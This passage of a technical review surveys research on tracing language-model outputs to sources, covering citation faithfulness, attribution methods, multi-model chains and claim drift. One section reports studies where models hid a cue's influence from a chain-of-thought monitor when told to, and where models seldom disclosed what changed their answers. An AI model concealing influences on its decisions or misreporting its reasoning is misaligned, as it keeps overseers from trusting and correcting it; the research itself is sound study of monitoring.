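Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether a model's answer came from the passages in its context. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They count the answer as coming from the context if it gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. For example, when they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another case, the altered passages said that the first iPhone came out in 1967, and the model repeated this. Its citation was faithful because the false date came from the passages.

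Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the context. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the passages.

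The exact rates depend on how far the new number is from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved years by 2 to 5, 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. A model may read an absurd date and reject it, so the test partly measures good judgement. Abbas and colleagues also found that an early version of their method had left the original years in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

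Abbas and colleagues then gave the claims to an automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a statement. It couldn't tell which answers came from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.51. They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary answers well, but in this test the cited passages contained a different date from the answer, which a careful reader would have noticed. The result mainly shows that the checker overlooks wrong dates. With unaltered passages, even a perfect check for support couldn't identify the answers from memory, because the passages would contain the right date.

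Knowing that a model has memorised a fact doesn't show that it answered from memory either. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given the altered passages, it followed the false number in 191 of these. Activations may provide better evidence. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated answers based on the context from answers based on memory with an F1 score of up to 0.96. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found. As with the exposure probes for injected instructions, though, a high score could partly reflect what the context contains rather than what the model used.

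### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (June 2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated one of similar structure. For example, when the document contains "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model names the capital and then cites the document. When the document contains an unrelated fact instead, the model should answer from memory and end the sentence without a citation.

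They used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into the other and measuring how the output changes. Their measure is the logit of an opening bracket, which begins a citation, minus the logit of a full stop. Suppose this difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one (invented numbers), and copying one component's activations from the relevant run raises it from −2 to 1. The score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

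(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

The model first matches names. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but swapping the activations at that one word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting a single attention head there could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%, which suggests that several conditions must be met at once.

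Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on its citation. The researchers would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had used that document. They infer that the model may choose a citation through a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues such as a shared name.

The interventions support their account of which parts of the model matter. Increasing the activity of the components they had identified by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and reducing that of others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. The evidence that citing is separate from answering is weaker, because they didn't map how the model produces the answer. The relevant document also differed from the unrelated one in both the country it named and the fact it stated, so a document that mentions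 Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The main experiments cover one model with one document at a time.

### Rewarding better citations

Developers can include citations in the training reward, but most such rewards measure whether the cited sources support the claims. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents, checks that the cited sources exist and uses another model to judge whether they support each claim. An agent can therefore earn the full citation reward for citing a source it never relied on, as long as that source supports the claim.

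Such a reward can backfire even as a measure of support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the passages support. The share of words it copied verbatim rose from 39% to 73%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its accuracy fell. They then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written in its own words and that added something to the question. The model wrote more sentences of this kind, although a copied sentence is one of the few whose source is hardly in doubt.

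SelfCite comes closer to rewarding faithful citations. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, it adds two quantities. One is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are deleted, and the other is the change when everything else is deleted:

reward = [log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

The two log p(r | C) terms cancel, leaving

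reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

If the statement has probability 0.4 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Like ContextCite, the calculation deletes text, but only to compare citations that the model has already proposed. For each statement, the model writes ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also used these selected citations to train the model to prefer citations like them.

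On a benchmark of five long-document tasks, training raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and F1 reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. The winning citations tended to be longer, so the researchers had to correct for length in training. Without this correction, the model cited far too much, and F1 on one task fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

These scores don't show that the citations became more faithful. The benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences support each statement, whereas the reward measures their effect on the model's output. Based on its formula, the reward should favour citing both of the two passages that state the same fact, which is an improvement on deleting one at a time. If the answer has probability 0.9 with either or both passages and 0.1 with neither, citing one earns log(0.9/0.9), which is zero, while citing both earns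 log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

The method has more trouble with facts the model already knows. If a statement has probability 0.85 with no context and 0.90 with a supporting passage, the reward is log(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, for citing that passage and −0.06 for citing nothing. The method picks the option with the highest reward even when the margin is this small, so it can train a model to cite a passage for something it would have written anyway.

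Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to test how well each part of the reward distinguishes answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the context. The drop after deleting the cited sentences had an average AUROC of 0.59, and the score for keeping only those sentences reached 0.67. The models hadn't been trained with SelfCite, and the reward may be better at choosing between passages than at detecting memory. But both figures are only modestly above chance, so SelfCite closes at most part of the gap. Running the four-word test on a model before and after SelfCite training would test this more directly.

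Zhou and colleagues use a method called CREDIT to train a model to end its answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". They run the removal test on each answer, correct that line to match the result, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. They score models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential items a model names and the share of non-influential items it leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50.

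CREDIT raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The same training with shuffled labels left the score at chance. One trained model still made mistakes in about one response in six, and training only on user suggestions made it worse at reporting other kinds of information. Most of the tests involved a short answer and a single item, which is much simpler than a report based on twenty web pages.

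### Does written reasoning mention the cue?

Without such training, models seldom mention what changed their answers. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading commercial and open models questions along with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it as an influence in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of cases, but also in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

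A model's written reasoning might reveal more than its final answer. Duzan and Stickland (August 2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, using seven reasoning models, including three versions of Claude 4.5. They added an irrelevant cue to a task and checked whether the answer changed. The cue might be a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices, or a patient's comment that Mercury was in retrograde. In the multiple-choice task, the cue was that the correct answers to the example questions were always in the same position.

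They also ran a version in which the prompt told the model to act on the cue and conceal that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5, which was told which cue to look for, read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the cue had shifted the model's behaviour. The middle column shows results with an added instruction of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, such as to focus on practical factors.

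| Task | Cue alone | Cue and instruction to ignore irrelevant details | Cue and instruction to use and conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% | 5% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 57% | 25% | 68% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 5% (six of the seven models) | not tested | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 57% | 94% |

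The models' reasoning usually revealed the cue more often when they were told to conceal it, because the instruction itself tended to appear in the reasoning. When the models were given only the cue, the results depended heavily on the task. Grok 3 Mini was the exception in the multiple-choice test, with reasoning that revealed the pattern in 75% of changed answers. Telling the models to focus on practical factors had a troubling effect, since it barely reduced how often the cue changed their choices but nearly eliminated the evidence of its influence.

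Reasoning was more informative when the model needed it to use the cue. Duzan and Stickland split the fact about the airline into a chain of statements about ownership and contracts, scattered through the prompt, which the model had to connect to discover the wage violation. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the cues they could rewrite this way.

The figures depend on the monitor, which agreed with human judgements in 88% of 120 cases. For the Claude models, it could read only a summary of the reasoning, so it may have missed something in the original. Models also sometimes discussed a cue in their reasoning and then dismissed it, so the reasoning may mention a cue even when the monitor detected no influence from it.

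Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning doesn't necessarily help someone who reads only the answer. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to do this, its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

### Why citations are still useful

Citations can work well for checking facts even when they are unfaithful. When the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested took an answer from the context, they cited a passage containing the relevant number in 86% to 99.5% of cases. A person can compare the answer with the cited passage. Another model can also do some of this checking. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares how well models judge whether cited web pages are relevant and support the claim.

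In the supplier example, suppose model A cites the news report for the late deliveries and the forum post for the unpaid debts. A reader can quickly see that the claim about debts rests on an anonymous post, and an investigator can start with the cited pages when deciding what to delete and test. But if the hidden line on the supplier's site made the summary more favourable, A may not cite it, because citations accompany claims and the line may only have made A leave some claims out.

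## Why do single-model methods not extend to a chain of models?

Every method so far explains one model's output by what that model learned or read. In a chain, the last model usually hasn't read the original sources. In the supplier example, model C reads only model B's rating, which is based on model A's summary of the web pages. An investigator who applies any of these methods to C can learn which words in B's rating mattered, but not which web page did.

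### What each method is missing

The table lists what an investigator needs to explain C's recommendation with each method, and why the answer can't be a web page.

| Method | What it needs | What is missing at model C |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | C's weights and training data | The pages entered the chain through A's context, so C's training data doesn't explain their effect |
| Context attribution by deletion | C's full context, and the ability to run C on parts of it | C's context contains B's rating but no page to delete |
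| Context attribution from attention | C's full context and attention weights | The attention weights cover only the text C read |
| Probes and attribution graphs | C's activations | A processed the pages in its own activations and passed on only text |
| The model's own citations | Numbered sources in C's context | C has nothing to cite except B's rating |

Suppose B's message reads "High risk. The supplier may be insolvent." ContextCite would delete sentences from this message and might find that C's advice depends on the second one. That result can be correct, but the forum post gets no score because ContextCite scores only text it can delete. Repeating the analysis on B might identify the sentence about debts in A's summary, and repeating it on A might identify the forum post. The investigator would then have three scores from three separate experiments and would still need a way to combine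 them.

Keeping the original sources in the context does not ensure that attribution will identify them. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) examines long conversations in which the whole history remains available. In one, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. The claim rested on a health problem the customer had mentioned earlier and on an insurance record. Attention-based attribution gave its highest score to a nearby message that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about whether the insurance applied.

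Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse. The model had already worked the facts into one of its own later messages, so its final answer drew on that message rather than on the sources. On airline and retail conversations, two attention-based methods found an average of 18% of the original sources in a single pass. Applying the methods again to each earlier message they identified raised the average to 87%. Language models wrote the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with annotations, not causal effect. The problem is harder in the supplier chain because the sources aren't in C's context.

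### Why gradients stop at the message

Within one model, an investigator can follow gradients from the output back to the input because every number in between varies smoothly. Two models in a chain are connected by sampled text, which doesn't vary smoothly. Suppose model A sends model B a one-word message, which is "high" with probability 0.60 and "low" with probability 0.40. If a small change in A's activations raises the probability of "high" to 0.61, a message that said "high" usually still says "high", and B receives the same input. The gradient of B's output with respect to A's activations is therefore zero, except at the point where the word flips. There, B's input changes all at once and the gradient doesn't exist.

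*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of systems built from several components, gives this as the reason developers can't train such systems end to end in the usual way. The average result over all the messages A might write does vary smoothly, and developers can estimate its gradient by sampling many messages. But this requires access to A's weights, and the estimates are noisy.

Some developers replace gradients with written feedback. *TextualVerifier* (2025) describes the best-known system, TextGrad, in which a language model criticises an output and suggests how to change the text that led to it. This feedback then passes back through the earlier stages. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) finds that this method breaks down in long chains, where the feedback may grow at every stage until it no longer fits in a model's context, or become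 too vague to improve anything. TextGrad was also built to improve prompts, and its feedback is a model's suggestion about what should change, not a measurement of what drove the output.

### When different companies own the stages

Context attribution by deletion works without gradients, but someone must be able to run each stage on altered text. In many chains, nobody can do that for every stage. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that deployed agents often run on closed-weight commercial models. An outsider can send such a model text and read the reply, but can't inspect its activations.

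Agents from different companies may reveal even less to each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, launched in April 2025, is an open standard for passing messages and tasks between agents. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a principle, meaning that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". If a research firm runs model A and a ratings agency runs model B, the company that runs C may see the rating and perhaps a short explanation, but it can't delete the forum post from A's context.

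This problem predates language models. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, consider a bank whose model uses a credit score and a fraud score from two other companies. Explaining the bank's model shows that the scores mattered, but not what produced them. To explain all three models together, one company would need access to the other two companies' models, which are trade secrets.

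Their solution is to pass the credit back one company at a time. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 620, compared with 700 for a typical applicant, and the bank finds that this difference lowered the chance of approval by 0.20 (the numbers are invented). The credit company finds that late payments account for 60 of the 80 missing points and a short credit history for the other 20. The share for late payments is then

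0.20 × 60/80 = 0.15

and the share for the short history is 0.05. No company has to reveal its model, although all of them have to cooperate and compare the applicant with the same typical applicants. The result only approximates the true Shapley values, but it held up well against slower methods in tests on a simulated lending system.

The calculation works because the credit company's whole message is one number, a score, so dividing by 80 makes sense. If the message were a summary of a supplier, there would be no obvious way to subtract one summary from another. An investigator could reduce each summary to a number, such as 1 if it calls the supplier high risk and 0 if it doesn't, but anything the number leaves out could still affect the next model.

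### Multiplying the scores from each stage

A shorter version of the supplier chain shows how much this can matter. Model A reads the web pages and writes one of three messages, and model B reads the message and decides whether to reject the supplier. The table gives invented probabilities that A writes each message, with and without one especially important page, and that B rejects the supplier after reading each message.

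| A's message | Probability with the page | Probability without the page | Probability that B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk, certain" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "High risk, hedged" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Low risk" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The probability that B rejects the supplier is

- with the page: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75
- without the page: 0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12

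The true effect of the page is 0.63.

Suppose an investigator works one stage at a time. The page raises the probability that A calls the supplier high risk from 0.2 to 0.9, an effect of 0.7. To measure the effect of that phrase on B, the investigator replaces the message A actually wrote with "low risk". If A wrote the certain version, B's probability of rejection falls from 0.9 to 0.1, an effect of 0.8, and multiplying the two effects gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If A wrote the hedged version, B's probability falls only from 0.2 to 0.1, and the product is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Neither estimate is right, and the first is eight times the second even though the page and both models are the same in the two cases.

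The error comes from treating two different messages as one. The page makes A more likely to write a high-risk verdict, and it also changes how A words it. Every high-risk verdict is hedged without the page, while eight in nine are certain with it. Multiplication would give the correct answer if B treated the two wordings alike. For example, if B rejected the supplier with probability 0.9 after either one, the true effect and the product would both be 0.56.

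An investigator can also get the right answer by taking each complete message separately, multiplying the change in its probability by B's probability of rejection, and adding up the results:

(0.8 − 0) × 0.9 + (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (0.1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.63

This is easy with three possible messages. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token messages, so in practice the investigator has to sample messages from A and see what B outputs for each.

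Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar gap between a document's effect on one step of a search agent's run and its effect on the whole run. In *Bridge Evidence*, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage alone doesn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

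The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They combined the changes in the final answer, the next search and the number of turns into one score. Over 23,322 deletions, this score had a rank correlation of −0.026 with how much each document helped a model that read it alone, so a document's usefulness by itself barely predicted its effect on the whole run.

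That correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because only 3.3% of the documents helped at all when read alone, which left little variation to correlate with. Measuring usefulness by search ranking avoids this problem and gave a similar result (−0.016). Deleting a document also improved the final answer slightly on average, so some of the effects may come from the agent's sensitivity to any change in its context rather than from the document's content. The experiment also followed one model over several steps, not several models.

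### Correct credit at each step, wrong credit overall

With binary credit, each step names the documents it depends on instead of scoring them. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, prove that combining steps by collecting these names can fail even when every step meets the strictest possible standard.

Their standard comes from Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*. A model receives a set of documents and returns an output together with a list of the documents it credits. For each document s, the definition compares two distributions:

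- P is the distribution of results when s is present, counting only the runs that don't credit s.
- Q is the distribution of results when someone removes s.

The model satisfies counterfactual credit attribution (CCA) if, for every document, it either always credits s or keeps P and Q close. Close means that for every set of results E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε × Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε × P(E) + δ

The numbers ε and δ set how much difference the definition allows. If both are zero, P and Q must be identical. The idea is that a document may go uncredited only if the result would have been much the same without it.

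Cohen and Zhang's counterexample has one document and a model that writes two tokens, each "a" or "b". With their parameter p set to 0.1, it works like this:

1. The first token is "a" with probability 0.1 and "b" with probability 0.9. The document makes no difference, and the model doesn't credit it.
2. If the first token was "a" and the document is present, the model writes "a" and credits the document half the time. The other half of the time it writes "b" and gives no credit. If the document is absent, the model always writes "b".
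3. If the first token was "b", the model always writes "a", and it always credits the document if the document is present.

Each step satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0. The document doesn't affect the first token. After "a", the runs without a credit always continue with "b", as they would without the document. After "b", the model always gives credit, which the definition allows. The complete outputs are:

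| Output | Probability with the document | Probability without the document |
|---|---|---|
| "aa" | 0.05, with credit | 0 |
| "ab" | 0.05, without credit | 0.10 |
| "ba" | 0.90, with credit | 0.90 |

With the document present, "ab" is the only output that comes without a credit, so P gives it probability 1. Q gives it probability 0.1. If δ is zero, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3. This lower bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, so perfect credit at every step does not guarantee anything about the whole output.

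The guarantee fails because the runs without a credit all happened to begin with "a", so they are not typical. The example is somewhat artificial, since the document makes no difference after "b" and the credit there is unnecessary. Without that credit, the gap would still be a factor of 1.9, down from 10.

Cohen and Zhang's theorem concerns one model writing token by token. They don't apply it to a chain in which each of two models performs one of the two steps, but doing so is reasonable if both models can read the document, for instance because both search the same database. The calculation doesn't depend on whether one model or two performs the steps. The theorem doesn't carry over to a chain in which only A reads the document. In that case, a CCA guarantee for A also covers whatever B writes, because B can't add any dependence on a document it never receives. Only A reads the document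 in the supplier chain, so A's credits would be enough if they reached the person reading C's recommendation.

### Adding credit to a finished model

Cohen and Zhang also ask whether someone could add credits to an existing model from outside. The added system can sample from the model and get the probability of any next token, but can't look inside the model. The system must satisfy CCA with δ = 0, leave the distribution of the model's text unchanged, and credit documents no more often than necessary.

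They prove that this can take an exponential number of queries. The proof uses a model that writes ℓ random bits and then one more. The last bit is also random, unless the document is present and the first ℓ bits match a secret string, in which case it is more likely to be 1 than 0. Finding the secret string takes about 2^ℓ queries, because there is little to do except try possible strings.

With a system that gave credit correctly, one could find the string much faster. The system would credit the document with a fixed probability whenever the text so far matched the beginning of the string, and never otherwise, so one could find the string bit by bit with roughly ℓ log ℓ uses of the system. Since no shortcut to the string exists, the system must itself make at least about 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ) queries to the model. For ℓ = 40 that is several billion, ignoring constant factors. The bound also holds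 if the system's probability of crediting the document can be off by any margin below one half.

This result concerns the worst case and depends on a demanding definition. In the example, the document changes the probabilities of the model's complete outputs by at most 2^−ℓ, or about one in a trillion for ℓ = 40. Cohen and Zhang find it odd that the definition still requires credit for the document, and they question whether CCA is the right standard. They leave open whether a positive δ or access to the model's internals would make the problem easier. The bound rules out a general tool that adds strict credits to any closed model, but it doesn't prevent an investigator from finding a web page with a large effect.

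### Treating the whole chain as one function

The most direct way to avoid these problems is to treat the whole chain as a single function and rerun every model with a page removed. In the shorter example, 100 runs with the page would produce about 75 rejections, and 100 runs without it would produce about 12. The difference in rejection rates estimates the true effect of 0.63. The investigator doesn't have to decide whether two messages mean the same thing.

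This directly measures the counterfactual effect on the whole system, and neither the multiplication example nor the non-composition theorem is an objection to it. It also disrupts the chain less than deleting a message between two models. If A loses one page, it still writes a normal summary for B to rate, but if B receives no summary, it may behave in ways it otherwise never would. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses this problem for teams of agents. It shows that removing an agent's message changes what later agents observe, and it bounds how much this can bias an estimate of the agent's contribution.

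Rerunning the chain requires control of every stage. The investigator must give A an altered set of pages and pass its new summary to the same versions of B and C, which is impossible if another company owns B and won't cooperate. Some stages also can't safely run twice, because they send emails or make payments. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore uses only simulated tools.

It also requires repeated sampling. With a single model, an investigator can hold the answer fixed and read its probability from one run. In a chain, the probability of C's recommendation depends on every summary and rating that A and B might have written, so the investigator has to generate many of them. Twenty runs with the page and twenty without would be enough to detect an effect of 0.63. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 50% to 55%, the investigator needs about 1,600 runs of each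 kind, or more than 9,000 model calls in a chain of three. If C's provider allows it, reading the probability of the final recommendation directly from C removes some of the noise.

Runs still need to be repeated with random sampling turned off, because commercial services still give varying answers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model that always chose the most probable token gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed, which slightly altered the arithmetic.

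### The average effect and the effect in one run

Comparing many runs shows how a page affects the chain on average, but someone investigating a particular decision may want to know whether the page made the difference that time. Comparing new runs with the original run can be misleading, because rerunning the chain changes more than the item being tested. Shah points out that redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws every random choice after it, so that step appears to have an effect.

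Mahale gives an exact example with four steps:

1. The first step is a coin toss that affects nothing.
2. The second is a search that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. The third is another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. The fourth copies the search result with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the second step (the search) and the fourth step. Suppose both were 1, so the outcome was 1. If an investigator redraws the search and reruns the fourth step, the outcome averages 0.5, a fall of 0.5. Redrawing the first coin toss and rerunning everything after it also gives an average of 0.5, so a toss that has no effect on the outcome appears to matter as much as the search.

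One remedy is to also run the unaltered chain many times and compare averages, but the result no longer describes the particular run. The other is to reuse the original random choices in the later steps. Redrawing the first coin toss then has exactly zero effect, while redrawing the search still lowers the outcome by 0.5.

Even then, a step can score zero and still have influenced the outcome. In one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the search result. The outcome is then the average of a number and its opposite, which is 0.5 whatever the search returns, so the search also scores zero. But if the investigator held the fourth step fixed, redrawing the search would change the outcome by 0.25 on average. The search affects the outcome in two ways that happen to cancel. Something similar could happen in a real chain if a web page made A's summary more favourable but also led a later checking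 stage to raise an alarm.

Reusing random choices is harder with language models, because the same random number can select a different token when the contexts differ. Mahale calculates that if removing a page moves 18% of the probability from some next tokens to others, the best possible method selects the same token with and without the page 82% of the time. These results come from mathematics and artificial data. Mahale has published a plan for a test on a working system but hasn't run the test.

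### The list of candidate sources

Finally, the investigator needs a list of sources to remove. The supplier example has three, but an agent that searches the web chooses its own pages and may choose others if one is missing. If A no longer finds the forum post, its search tool may return a copy of the same allegation from another site. The investigator has to switch off the search and supply saved copies of the original pages to measure the effect of the post itself, but has to leave the search on to learn what would have happened if the post had never existed.

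Either way, the test covers only the inputs on the list. If nobody recorded that A also read an old email about the supplier, the investigator will leave the email in place in every run, and comparing the runs will not reveal its effect.

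## How much of a source survives as text passes between models?

In a chain like the supplier example, a web page can affect the last model only through the messages in between. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much of the page those messages can carry. How much they carry in practice depends on the models, their instructions and the format of the messages.

### The data processing inequality

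Let S be the content of a source, M₁ the message that model A writes after reading it, and M₂ the message that model B writes after reading M₁. If B's message depends on the source only through A's message, it can't carry more information about the source than A's message does. In symbols, if p(M₂ | M₁, S) = p(M₂ | M₁), then

I(S; M₂) ≤ I(S; M₁)

This is the data processing inequality. I(S; M) is the mutual information between S and M, the average amount, in bits, by which reading M reduces uncertainty about S. The proof splits the information in both messages together in two ways:

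I(S; M₁, M₂) = I(S; M₁) + I(S; M₂ | M₁) = I(S; M₂) + I(S; M₁ | M₂)

The term I(S; M₂ | M₁) is zero, because B's message adds nothing about the source for someone who already has A's. The last term can't be negative, so I(S; M₁) is at least I(S; M₂).

Suppose a page is equally likely to allege unpaid debts or not, so whether it does is one bit of information. If each model in the chain reverses the message it receives one time in ten, A's message is wrong 10% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about the page. B's is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits, and C's is wrong 24% of the time and carries 0.20 bits.

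The limit no longer applies if a later model can reach the source by another route, such as its own web search. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) describes *re-grounding*, which deliberately creates such a route by including the original problem in a later stage's input. The paper found that chains whose later stages read only the previous output can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at the handover between stages.

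A chain may still do better than a single model despite the inequality. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model may use a long context poorly, as if it were reading a damaged copy. Well-chosen messages can then preserve more of the relevant information than the single model uses, though never more than the full context contains.

Short messages can usually hold enough information to identify a source. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most roughly 1,101 bits (64 × log₂ 150,000) of information about the activations of the model that wrote them. Picking out one page among a billion takes only 30 bits.

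Part of a source can be lost before a model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes software that cuts a tool's result to fit a length limit. If the software keeps only the beginning, whether a piece of information survives may depend only on its position. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can also struggle to use a message that arrives complete.

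### Losing the content and losing the link

A message can repeat a source's claim without preserving where the claim came from. Suppose the forum post alleges that the supplier owes €2 million, and A writes, "The supplier owes €2 million." B can't tell whether the claim came from an anonymous post, a news report or A's training data. If A writes instead, "A forum post raises some concerns", B can tell that the source is a forum post, but not that the post alleges a €2 million debt.

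The inequality also applies to the link between a claim and its source page. Let L be the page that the claim came from. If A would write the same sentence whichever page it had used, then I(L; M₁) = 0, and no later model can identify the page from A's message, even if it copies the claim exactly.

### Unsupported claims in a chain of five models

Cao and Dou (November 2026) measured both kinds of loss in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that the Wikipedia evidence in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, neither supports nor contradicts, and passed each one through five stages. Each stage read only the previous stage's text and, with no new evidence to check it against, wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next.

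Cao and Dou used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and repeated every run with three random seeds. In the same-model chains, one model handled all five stages, and the results are averages over the five models. The mixed chain always ran in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite.

They scored the outputs with a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. An output counts as equivalent if it and the original claim each follow from the other. They also split each output into separate factual statements and calculated the share that neither the claim nor any available evidence supports. This share is listed in the table as added detail.

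| Stage | Same model, equivalent | Same model, added detail | Mixed models, equivalent | Mixed models, added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Qwen in the mixed chain) | 74.7% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 (Gemma) | 68.9% | 25.8% | 90.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 (Llama) | 65.8% | 28.5% | 79.3% | 14.8% |
| 4 (Mistral) | 64.0% | 30.1% | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| 5 (Granite) | 62.7% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 59.0% |

In the same-model chains, equivalence fell by 37 percentage points. The first stage accounted for 25 of those points, and the drop was smaller at each later stage. If every stage had changed a quarter of the claims that were still intact, only 23% would have survived. A model may change a claim into wording it tends to produce, then mostly repeat that wording at later stages.

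The mixed chain looks much worse, but over half of its loss came at the fourth stage, which used Mistral. The order of the models never changed, so we can't tell from the result whether the cause was Mistral, its position or the changes made before it, as Cao and Dou acknowledge. The models also differ a lot on their own. Qwen kept 93.5% of claims equivalent at the first stage, so the other four must have averaged about 70%. The experiment is good evidence that some chains lose most of a claim's meaning, but not that mixing models causes the loss.

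The scoring also has weaknesses. Cao and Dou chose its thresholds to fit 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had checked, and don't report testing them on other outputs. At the end of the mixed chain, 20.7% of outputs contradicted the original claim, but some of these may be improvements, since the original claims had no support. The scoring would probably also count a cautious remark such as "this could not be verified" as added detail.

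### Attaching a record to each claim

Cao and Dou then repeated the experiment with a structured record instead of plain text. The record contained the claim, whether it had support, its source, any evidence and its transmission history. Each model had to return all the fields in the same format.

In the same-model chains, at least 96.9% of claims remained equivalent at every stage, and added detail never exceeded 2.1%. In the mixed chain, all claims were still equivalent after three stages and 95.7% were after five, with 2.9% added detail. Both results are much better than those for plain text.

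The link survived less reliably than the content. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, 95.8% of claims kept their meaning, but only 64.6% of outputs reproduced the whole record correctly. The share of correct records rose to 99.9% at the fifth stage because Cao and Dou compared each output only with the record that stage had received. Their figures imply that the share of runs in which the record passed at all five stages was somewhere between 64.2% and 64.6% for the mixed chain, and between 52% and 84% for the same-model chains.

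The format may explain much of the improvement in content. In the plain-text version, a model had to write a summary. Here it received the claim in a labelled field and had to return a claim in a similar field, which was easiest to do by copying. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, the measured difference in meaning from the original was 0.000, which suggests that the models mostly copied the claims word for word.

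A fairer comparison would use the same format without the support status, source, evidence and history. Cao and Dou leave tests of the separate parts to future work. Copying may be what a developer wants for a single claim, but model A in the supplier example has to condense three web pages, so it can't copy everything.

### Broken telephones

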